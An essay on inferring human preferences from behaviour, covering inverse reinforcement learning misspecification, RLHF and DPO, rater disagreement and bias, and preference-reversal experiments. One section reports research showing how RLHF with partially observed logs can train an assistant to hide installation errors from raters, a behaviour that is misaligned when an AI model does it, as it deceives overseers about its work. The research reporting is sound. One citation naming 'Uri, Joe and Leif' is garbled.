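In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans simulated a similar case in which the computer also inferred how noisy the person's choices were. By the sixth day, the noisily rational model assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she did it on the last day, the model attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly its starting point. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

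### Missing information and long-term plans

The observer can also be wrong about what a person knows or is able to do. Steinhardt and Evans mention someone who takes a drug that doesn't work. She may believe that it works, she may have picked up the wrong pill, or she may want the side effects. Another person keeps forgetting his passwords, and an observer whose model leaves out forgetting might conclude that he likes resetting them. If the observer thinks someone could have done something that was impossible for her, he may infer that she was keen to avoid it.

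Long-term plans can also mislead an observer. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes her goal could be right every day, but if it is slightly wrong about how she plans, it may be right on fewer than 99. An observer who picks the model with the best predictions would then conclude that she enjoys boring tasks.

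A better understanding of her goal might also improve the predictions in small ways, since people study differently for an exam than for fun. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable, but they cite a contrary precedent from language modelling. Linguists had good reasons to think sentences have a tree structure, yet models that treated a sentence as a string of words predicted the next word better.

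The available records make this harder. Websites have short records of many people, and even their long records leave out most of what happens offline. A log may show a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam she was preparing for.

### Which errors are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard models are robust to. Let f be the observer's model of how people turn rewards into behaviour, and let g be how the observed person actually does so. If her true reward function is R, the observer sees the policy g(R) and looks for a reward function R′ such that f(R′) = g(R). The model is robust to the error if every such R′ is close enough to R.

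The paper uses two standards for "close enough". The weaker one requires R and R′ to have the same best policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. Both apply to an observer with unlimited data, so any failure is due to the model of the person.

| What the observer assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
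|---|---|---|
| She always takes a best action | None | None |
| She is Boltzmann rational | Any, as long as she takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Only a wrong β |
| She maximises reward plus entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | Only a wrong β |

If the same β applies to everything a person does, an observer who assumes the wrong β will still rank her policies correctly. The softmax formula depends only on β multiplied by the reward, so an observer who assumes twice the true β infers rewards half the true size, which leaves the ranking unchanged. If she is careful at work and careless at home, an observer who assumes a single β will still find her best policy but may rank the others wrongly.

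The difference between the two standards can matter a great deal. Imagine a diner choosing among three dishes. Fish is worth 10 to her, pie 9, and a curry containing nuts, to which she is allergic, −100. She orders the best dish 90 per cent of the time and each of the other two 5 per cent of the time, however good or bad they are. An observer who assumes she is Boltzmann rational correctly concludes that she likes fish best, but wrongly concludes that she likes the pie and the curry equally. If the fish runs out, he may order her the curry.

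Maximum entropy models are more fragile because they assign value to having more options. Suppose a driver can go left on a road worth 2, or right to a choice of two roads worth 2.2 each. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she goes right on 55 per cent of trips. The maximum entropy model adds ln 2, or about 0.7, to the value of going right because of the extra option. An observer who uses this model would expect her to go right more often than that if all three roads were equally good. He therefore concludes that the roads on the right are about 0.5 worse than the left one, and recommends the left.

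The woman with the report does not meet even the generous condition for the Boltzmann model. Starting at once is her best action, but on most days she puts it off.

### Wrong discount factors and wrong beliefs about the world

None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. This is because of potential shaping, which gives a person a reward for entering a state and takes it back when they leave.

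Suppose two women have a discount factor of 0.9 and the same rewards, except that one of them gets an extra 900 for entering a certain street and an extra penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. When she enters, the penalty is worth 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 to her, so the two cancel and she behaves exactly like the other woman. An observer will therefore infer the same rewards for both. But if he assumes a discount factor of 0.91, the extra rewards no longer cancel, because 900 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −10. If the other rewards are around 1, this difference outweighs them, and he must be badly wrong about at least one of the women.

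A similar problem arises when the observer is wrong about the transition probabilities. Suppose a walker on ice who tries to step to the right is equally likely to land directly to the right, ahead and to the right, or behind and to the right. One walker gets a reward of 1 for each landing place. Another gets −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each of the other two. Both get 1 on average, so they behave the same way. An observer who doesn't know about the ice thinks a step to the right always lands directly to the right, so he can't tell whether the walker likes or dislikes landing there.

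These examples are contrived, because few people get a reward of 900 that a cost of 1,000 cancels a moment later. But education and saving for retirement do involve large costs and benefits at different times, and economists' estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely.

### How large can the error be?

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate could only classify an inferred reward as right or wrong. They guessed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that this is not guaranteed.

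To show this, they needed a way to measure the distance between two reward functions. Comparing the numbers directly doesn't work, because doubling every reward changes all the numbers but not the ranking of policies. They used a measure called STARC, which has three steps:

1. Remove everything that never affects the ranking of policies, such as deposits.
2. Rescale both reward functions to the same size.
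3. Take half the ordinary distance between them.

The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. It is 0.5 if only one of them gives every policy the same value. Suppose three dishes are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a diner. Swapping the values of the two worst dishes gives a distance of 0.5, and reversing the whole order gives a distance of 1. The distance also limits the harm a helper can do by using the wrong reward function to choose between two plans. As a share of the gap in value between her best and worst plans, the person's loss is at most a constant multiplied by the distance.

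Skalse and Abate proved that if the observer is even slightly wrong about either the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the distance can be as large as 0.5. In that worst case, the observer would do about as well by assuming that the person doesn't care about anything.

A small error in the predicted policy can be worse still, making the distance between the inferred and true rewards arbitrarily close to 1. If β = 1, someone who prefers A to B by 0.01 chooses A 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone who prefers B by 0.01 chooses A 49.75 per cent of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the model can therefore lead us to infer the opposite of what a person prefers. Ruling out people with very small rewards doesn't help, because someone with large rewards that cancel can still be almost indifferent between her options.

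STARC does not measure how strongly someone prefers one thing to another, which makes this last result look worse than it often is. If the woman is almost indifferent between A and B, getting her preference backwards hardly matters to her. It matters much more if she cares a lot but chooses carelessly, and her choices would look the same in both cases.

### When does the error stay in proportion?

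Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion, although they also began with a bad case. Suppose someone who likes quiet music is setting the volume on a stereo. A quirk makes her a billion times more likely than the observer's model predicts to choose a setting within a tiny interval around full volume. If the interval is narrow enough, she will still almost never choose a setting in it, so the model's predictions are nearly perfect. But if the observer's only observation falls in that interval, he will conclude that she likes loud music.

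Hong and colleagues proved that for continuous choices like this one, an equally misleading quirk exists for any set of observations and any limit on the model's error. They think such cases are unlikely in practice, because someone would have to design the quirk around the observations. They also proved that the error stays in proportion under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter changes, the probability of each choice must rise to a single, clearly curved peak and then fall. If c measures how sharp the curve is, then on average

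(error in the reward parameters)² ≤ (2/c) × (divergence between the model and the person).

The divergence measures how badly the model predicts her choices in the situations she actually gets into. If c = 1 and the divergence is 0.01, the typical error is at most about 0.14. The condition can fail even in a simple maze, where going up is best if the goal's value is very low or very high, but not if it is in between.

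A related bound covers short-sighted people, but it can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it allows a divergence of about 167, even though a model that guessed at random would have a divergence of at most 1.6.

The experiments are more reassuring, because in every case better models of the person gave smaller errors in the inferred reward. In three small mazes, simulated people could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer point worth 1, and 30 per cent of their moves went astray. Some underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted. In a game about landing a spacecraft, the observer had to infer where the landing pad was. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real players of this game, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity.

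These results don't contradict the worst cases. The observer had to infer only one number, so there could be no large rewards that cancel each other out. Skalse and Abate object that real problems rarely have a unique best-fitting reward, and that two reward functions can be numerically similar but produce opposite rankings. Still, the experiments suggest that a rough model of a person can be enough when the observer already knows most of what that person wants.

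Larger errors in the model of the person do more damage to the inference. Chan and colleagues found that inference was far worse when the observer treated biased people as Boltzmann rational than when it knew their biases. For example, a person may walk to a small reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a bigger one. An observer that assumes she is Boltzmann rational then concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the big one.

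### Does a better model solve the problem?

The obvious remedy for the woman with the report is a model with hyperbolic discounting, but even the correct model of such a person may not reveal her best policy. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved this. Its example is someone who buys a gym membership intending to exercise, then goes home instead. The second column below adds an invented woman who behaves the same way. Both discount a reward t steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + t), and neither foresees her change of mind.

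| | Wants to get fit | Likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefit afterwards | 30 | 0 |
| Value of her best plan at the start | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising once she is a member | −16 + 30/2 = −1 | −1 |
| Undiscounted total if she exercises | 13 | 0 |
| Undiscounted total if she buys and goes home | −1 | 1 |

Both women value buying at 1 and exercising at −1 when they make each choice, so they choose with the same probabilities. Without discounting, exercising is better for the first woman and going home is better for the second. Even a friend who knows exactly how they discount can't tell from their choices which of them to encourage to exercise.

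*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for an expert whose behaviour in every environment fits one reward function close to her true one. The learned reward then works in new environments about as well as the expert would. This covers someone who is slightly mistaken about the goal, but not the woman with the report. She would write it today if it were due today but puts it off when it isn't, and no single reward function would make a Boltzmann-rational person do both reliably.

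*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how behaviour corresponds to rewards without a model of the person. Like the first algorithm of Shah and colleagues, this method needs some tasks with known rewards.

### Copying someone and learning what she wants

If a machine only has to imitate a person, the reward it uses need not match her real intentions as long as it helps the machine copy her, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The observer chose the reward because, combined with his model of the person, it reproduces her behaviour. If the machine uses the same model to decide what to do, the error in the reward cancels the error in the model.

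The errors in the inferred reward and in the model of the woman stop cancelling when the machine uses the reward to plan better than she does. An efficient assistant that has inferred that she doesn't care about her report might turn the work down for her. Imitation can also fail when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears, a machine that has inferred that someone enjoys boring tasks will predict that she won't take it.

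Even perfectly predicting someone's choices in every possible situation wouldn't be enough to learn what she values, as the cake eater example showed. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is sure he would relapse. An assistant that offered him cigarettes would probably not be helping him. They mention relying on the choices people make after careful thought, perhaps after consulting experts or trying the options. Predicting those choices would be enough only if careful thought brings people's choices closer to their values, which is another normative assumption.

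## What do people's comparisons of AI answers reveal about what they want?

An engineer can show a person two options and ask which is better, instead of only observing the choices she happens to face. She can answer even if she could not produce either option herself. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, for example, but most can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Developers train chatbots on such comparisons, partly because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

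### From picks to scores

Most later work follows a method from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. It has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. An agent acts in a simulated world and uses reinforcement learning to collect as much predicted reward as it can.
2. A person sees pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. She picks the better clip, calls them equally good, or says she can't compare them.
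3. A neural network adjusts its predictions of the reward to fit all her picks so far.

The third part uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If clip A has score r(A) and clip B has score r(B), the probability that she picks A is

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

This is the softmax formula for two options with β = 1. A clip's score is the sum of the rewards in it. Suppose people pick A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C 73 per cent of the time. Then A scores 1 point more than B, and B 1 point more than C. A therefore scores 2 points more than C, and the formula predicts that people will pick A over C 88 per cent of the time. In the same way, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

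The contractors took three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips and spent 30 minutes to five hours on each task. They judged less than 1 per cent of what the agents did, but this was enough to teach the agents most of the robotics tasks and video games in the study. Teaching the backflip took about an hour of someone's time.

Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To apply it to a chatbot, developers usually start by training a language model on examples of good answers. They then ask people to choose between pairs of its answers and fit a reward model to those choices. The reward model is a network that takes a question and an answer and produces a score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without the penalty, the chatbot could drift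 towards kinds of answers that nobody had compared, for which the scores are unreliable.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to a question, let π(y) be the probability after training, and let λ be the strength of the penalty. A model that makes the best trade-off between reward and penalty satisfies

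r(y) = λ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + constant,

where the constant is the same for every answer to that question. It cancels when we subtract one answer's score from another's, so developers can put the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust them until they fit the picks. If λ = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, for example, A's implied lead is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, which predicts that people pick A 53 per cent of the time. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this as much simpler and more stable than RLHF. But it relies on the same account of how people choose, so it has the same problems when that account is wrong.

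By 2026, developers were also training models with rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain. A language model scores each answer against the list. *Rubricon* (2026) reports training a model this way on 1,204 health questions. Some rubrics come from people's comparisons. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a model writes a rubric to explain why people preferred one output to another, and a check confirms that the rubric favours the same output. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a rubric can favour the right answer while giving its criteria the wrong weights, so people's choices alone don't determine the rubric. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for its Mythos 5 model has a section on crowd workers, so people presumably still supply some judgments directly.

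The Bradley–Terry formula makes three assumptions about the people who do the comparing:

- **One scale.** A single score for each answer explains everybody's picks.
- **Random error.** When someone picks the lower-scoring answer, she does so by chance, and she does it less often when the difference is large.
- **Equal reliability.** The rationality parameter β is the same for every person and every pair.

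Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula because people sometimes make mistakes however much two clips differ. They assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, which meant no clip could have more than a 95 per cent chance of being chosen. They also left out the pairs that people said they couldn't compare, although the network still gave both clips a score.

### When raters want different things

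Suppose 60 per cent of raters think answer A is 1 point better than answer B, and 40 per cent think B is 4 points better than A. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 point. But if raters only pick the answer they like more, A gets 60 per cent of the picks, and its fitted score is higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. That gap would be the same if the minority thought B was 400 points better.

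Raters' random mistakes would help here. If every rater followed the softmax formula with β = 1, those who slightly prefer A would pick A 73 per cent of the time, and those who strongly prefer B would pick B 98 per cent of the time. B would then get 55 per cent of all picks, but its fitted lead would be only about 0.2, when its real lead is 1.

A fair objection to the average is that it makes sense only if we can compare one rater's points with another's, which choices alone don't allow. But counting picks isn't neutral, because the developer has decided to give every rater the same influence, however much each has at stake.

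*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from poorer families pay for college. A chatbot trained on everyone's choices learns to leave the grants out. This saves most users a little time, but a poorer student might not learn how to pay for college.

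Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited picks between randomly chosen pairs of answers, the scores fitted to those picks rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of picks it gets against the other answers. The order of two answers can therefore depend on a third. For example, if 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, then A scores higher than B when only those two are compared. When C is included, B scores higher, averaging 70 per cent of picks to A's 60 per cent.

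| Average share of picks | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers honestly | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| The majority pretend to prefer C to B | 60% | 40% | 50% |

If all raters answer honestly, B gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to C, even though most prefer A to B. The majority can put A first by claiming to prefer C to B. Real raters may do something similar. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people who believed a system would learn from their answers sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted.

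The fitted order matches the average order if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average from comparisons. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't show how much the grants matter to the students who need them.

They also studied a real set of comparisons that Anthropic had collected. Raters had been told to pick the more helpful and honest answer for half of the pairs, and the less harmful one for the other half. A reward model trained on all the pairs isn't given the instruction that the rater was following. The researchers tested several reward models on "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

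| Reward model trained on | Scores the harmful answer above a safe one | Agrees with raters about which answer is more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness picks | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness picks | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, scoring each answer by its worst plausible score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Their remedy, shown in the last row, is to have the model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed or were following different instructions. The developer can judge each answer by a score near the bottom of its range. This suits harmful content, because a harmful answer does badly even if many raters found it helpful. For other subjects, the same rule could let a few people with extreme views block an answer that nearly everyone else wants.

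### Do people judge the outcome or the decision?

Even a single rater may not judge the way the formula assumes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. One clip ends just before the car crashes. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Adding up the rewards in each clip makes the first one better, because only the second includes any damage, but most people would probably prefer the second.

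Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best that the driver could have done. If nothing is left to chance,

regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the highest return available from that point on. Suppose a delivery van is ten steps from its destination, each step costs 1 and arriving is worth 50, so V(start) = 40. In one clip it drives two steps closer, and in another it drives two steps further away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a model that adds up rewards predicts that people will pick each half the time. The regret is 40 − (−2 + 42) = 0 for driving closer and 40 − (−2 + 38) = 4 for driving away, so the regret model predicts that 98 per cent will pick the first clip.

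When chance affects the outcome, the regret model uses an action's expected result rather than its actual one. A bad decision to buy a lottery ticket counts against the clip even if the ticket wins.

To test the two models, the researchers taught people a delivery game with known rewards, including 50 points for reaching the destination and a loss of 50 for hitting a sheep. They then collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret model typically gave people's actual picks a probability of about 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for adding up rewards and 50 per cent for guessing (average prediction errors of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69). The regret model is better, but still far from a complete account of how people choose. It also learned to drive well from fewer comparisons, although both models did well when they had all of them.

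Using the wrong model can reverse the goal. If the van earned 1 for each step instead of losing 1, the total for every two-step clip would rise by 4. The differences between clips would stay the same, so anyone who judged by total reward would make the same choices. But the van would now do best by never arriving. The regret model avoids this problem because it takes into account where each clip could lead. However, it assumes that people can recognise the best decision, which is doubtful if the agent knows more about the task than they do.

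The distinction matters less for chatbots when raters compare complete answers. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) showed that the usual way of training language models follows from either account. They expect the distinction to matter more when raters compare tasks with many steps.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that they could change how people judge. Everyone in their main experiments learned the same rewards for a delivery game. Some people then saw each clip's total reward and others saw its regret. Each group's picks followed the number it saw more closely, although nobody had told them to use it. Teaching people to work out either number also changed their picks. When people moved to a new game, training in total reward still had an effect but training in regret did not, perhaps because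 the regret training had tired them out. Changing only the wording of the question also changed picks in some cases. A reward model trained on such picks therefore partly reflects how the researchers asked, even when everyone has the same goal.

### What raters can't see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what happens when raters see only part of what an assistant does. If a rater sees everything and follows the softmax formula, unlimited comparisons of complete courses of events reveal the return of each one up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy. A rater who sees only a log of the assistant's work can compare only what she thinks happened.

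Suppose an assistant has to install some software and can hide any error messages. If the log doesn't mention the software, the rater thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the assistant never tried to install it, and a 10 per cent chance that it tried, failed and hid the error. The values below are made up.

| What happened | True value | What the log shows | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
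| The installation worked | 6 | Success | 6 |
| It failed and the error is visible | −5 | An error | −5 |
| It failed and the assistant hid the error | −10 | Nothing | 0.1 × (−10) = −1 |
| The assistant didn't try | 0 | Nothing | −1 |

If the installation works half the time, trying it with errors visible is worth 0.5 on average, and the rater values it correctly. Trying it with errors hidden is worth −2 on average, but the rater values it at 2.5, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors. If she thought an empty log was more likely than not to mean a hidden failure, she would prefer a visible error to an empty log, and RLHF would no longer train the assistant to hide errors.

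Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the assistant improves its scores by making the rater overestimate it more. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the assistant gives up something of value so that the rater won't underestimate it. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work she has done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. An assistant might fill the log with details the rater would rather not read, because a suspicious rater would take a short log as a sign that the assistant had done nothing.

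They proved that if the same events always produce the same log, any policy that RLHF wrongly favours over the best one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The result also covers direct preference optimisation.

A developer could try to correct for this by including the rater's beliefs in the formula. In four simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that was given the rater's beliefs found it in three, one of them by luck. The corrected version can fail because a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the rater's choices show only how she values an average of the two, not how much she minds the hiding. If the log has no ambiguity of this kind, small mistakes in the developer's account of her beliefs cause only small mistakes in inferring what she wants. But developers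 would first have to find out what real raters believe, which is hard to learn from their choices. Developers could also have people check a small share of the work in full, which is more expensive, and combine their judgments with the cheaper ones.

### Who decides which picks are biased?

Raters can make the same mistake even when they see everything and agree about what they want. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, Linda is a bright, outspoken woman who was concerned about social justice as a student. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If most raters make this mistake, the Bradley–Terry formula treats the wrong answer as the one people want.

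Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the rater's pick reflects a bias. The formula is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. In the larger of their two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A pick with D = 0.2 therefore gets a β above 0.99, while one with D = 0.6 gets a β below 0.01 and has almost no effect on the scores. With these settings, the method comes close to deleting the picks that the judge distrusts.

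The researchers used two sets of questions designed to provoke biases. The BRU dataset has 205 questions on eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy, and the CogBias dataset has about 29,000 questions on 29 biases. Each question had one biased answer and one that counted as correct. The researchers generated picks between the two answers instead of collecting them from human raters, with three picks of the biased answer for every pick of the correct one. They then trained a language model on these picks. The table shows how often the model answered new questions correctly.

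| | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 42.4% | about 41% |
| Trained with β = 1 for every pick | 1.8% | about 10% |
| Trained with β adjusted by the judge | 67.6% | 49.2% |

A quarter of the CogBias picks were correct, but when β was fixed, fewer than one in fifty of the trained model's answers were. A three-to-one majority gives the biased answer a lead of ln 3, or about 1.1 points, and reinforcement learning then trains the model to give the higher-scoring answer nearly every time. Adjusting β prevented this in both datasets, but on BRU the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant because the test had only 21 questions.

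The method depends heavily on the judge. On CogBias, for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, accuracy was more than 80 points higher than with fixed-β training. It hardly changed for the four biases on which the judge was close to guessing. On BRU, the judge had to both recognise questions that tempt people into a mistake and consider which answer the rater had picked.

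The result is less surprising because every pair contains one correct answer and one biased answer, so a judge that can spot the bias can identify the correct answer with little help from the raters. Horter and colleagues expect language models to be better at recognising a bias than at avoiding it, which would make such a judge useful even if it couldn't answer the questions well.

Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as merely noisy can be worse than keeping one's initial guess about what she wants. A very low β avoids most of that damage by nearly ignoring the suspect picks, but it also gives up whatever one could have learned from them with an exact model of the bias.

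Somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. Here, the people who built the datasets decided which answers were correct, and the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each CogBias bias to find where the judge was consistently wrong and reverse its verdicts. These are normative assumptions. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret people's picks only in situations where psychologists have long found that people choose less rationally.

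That reply works for the Linda problem, because hardly anyone who understood the problem would defend the popular answer. It is weaker when the question is what someone wants. The BRU dataset includes the sunk cost fallacy, which means continuing with something only because one has already spent time or money on it. A woman who wants advice on finishing a dull evening course may be making this mistake, or she may value finishing what she starts. Psychologists can show that many people make the mistake, but that doesn't show that she is making it. If the judge is wrong about her, the training discards a real preference, and this is most likely to happen to people who want something unusual. The developer could ask her to reconsider her pick, but if she changes it, she may have noticed a mistake or may just be deferring to the person who told her it was one.

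## Do people have settled preferences behind their choices?

A woman who changes her pick when a developer asks her to reconsider may have had no settled preference until he asked. Most methods of inferring preferences assume that the preference exists before the choice and that the choice is evidence of it, even if noisy or biased. Psychologists have tested this by asking people the same question in two ways.

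### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed students pairs of bets like this one:

- **Safe bet:** a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
- **Long shot:** a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each. Someone who prefers the safe bet should price it higher, but many students who had chosen the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot.

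| Experiment | Students | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 14 | 56% | 11% |

Each percentage is a share of the cases in which students had made that choice. In the experiment with real bets, students played for up to $8 on a roulette wheel. They answered every question three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. They also had a good reason to name honest prices. The experimenter drew a random offer for each bet, and the student sold the bet if the offer was at least as high as his price and played it if the offer was lower. Exaggerating could therefore only make him miss an offer he would have liked.

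Careless answers don't explain the reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried a model in which each student has one true preference and sometimes misreports it. When they solved for the share of students who truly preferred the safe bet, they got imaginary numbers. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals either, because the students who reversed themselves had rated their preferences as strongly as those who didn't.

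Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. A choice has no such starting point, and people can compare the bets feature by feature. The experiment with buying prices supports this. Across its 49 pairs, the size of the prize affected prices but not choices, and the size of the possible loss affected choices but not prices.

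The experimenters interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for real money and urged them to be consistent. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only when they saw how someone could use their answers to take points from them forever, as the dealer did with the stamp collector. Two refused to change anything. One student in a Lichtenstein and Slovic transcript had chosen the safe bet all three times, but he had priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. His prices imply that he preferred the long shot, which contradicts his choices, and both patterns are too consistent to look like slips.

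Economists were suspicious of these results. In 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit them by repeating the experiment with controls for every economic explanation they could think of, but the reversals persisted. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among the customers of a Las Vegas casino, as they reported in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

### Prices from a social security number

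An observer could notice that the students with the bets gave inconsistent answers. But Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec argue in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) that even consistent answers may not come from a settled preference.

In one experiment, 55 business students looked at six products, such as wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They wrote down whether they would buy each one at an arbitrary price, the last two digits of their social security number in dollars. Then they wrote down the most they would pay. Some students actually bought a product based on their answers, so they all had a reason to answer honestly.

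The 20 per cent of students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while the 20 per cent with the lowest offered $16. For the other products, the highest group offered two to three times as much as the lowest. But over 95 per cent of students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine more than an ordinary one. The students seemed to know which product was better, but not how much either was worth to them.

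Ariely and colleagues suggest that a person starts with only a range of acceptable prices, perhaps $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and $10 to $50 for the better one. A price of $25 for the ordinary bottle falls within her range, so if someone asks whether she would pay it, something irrelevant may lead her to say yes. She then treats that answer as a precedent, so she will certainly pay $25 for the better bottle, and she will name a higher price for it.

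A shopper like this could pass every consistency test that Samuelson and his successors devised. If she remembers her earlier choices and tries not to contradict them, an observer can construct a utility function that fits them all. But he would have constructed a different function if she had been asked a different question first.

In another experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant 30-second screech through headphones. The experimenters asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the payment they would need to hear it for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Those who had first considered 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, and those who had considered 50 cents asked for 60. They all knew what the sound was like, so missing information about it can't explain the difference. But a person might reasonably take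 the experimenter's offer, unlike a social security number, as a hint about fair payment.

Later work has found weaker effects. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of how an initial number affects the prices people name. The correlation between that number and the price averaged between 0.27 and 0.29, and about 0.2 when the number was openly random, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the study with social security numbers. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers judgments of every kind, reports a large effect overall but a small or absent one for random numbers. In Amsterdam, 316 people rolled a die to set the first price for a bottle of wine, and that price made no detectable difference to the one they named afterwards.

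Some of the reported failures to replicate are disputed. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that the results of one well-known failed replication were entirely consistent with the original. Still, the original experiment probably exaggerates how much a meaningless number can change the price people put on something familiar. The preference reversals are stronger evidence that preferences partly depend on the question people are asked, because they have persisted despite attempts to remove them.

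### Are the preferences waiting to be discovered?

After failing to get rid of the reversals, Plott proposed a different defence of settled preferences. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he argued that people do have consistent preferences but have to discover them. Someone facing an unfamiliar task is prone to many biases. With practice and enough at stake, she arrives at choices that reflect what she wanted all along. If Plott is right, an observer should ignore people's early choices and wait for later ones.

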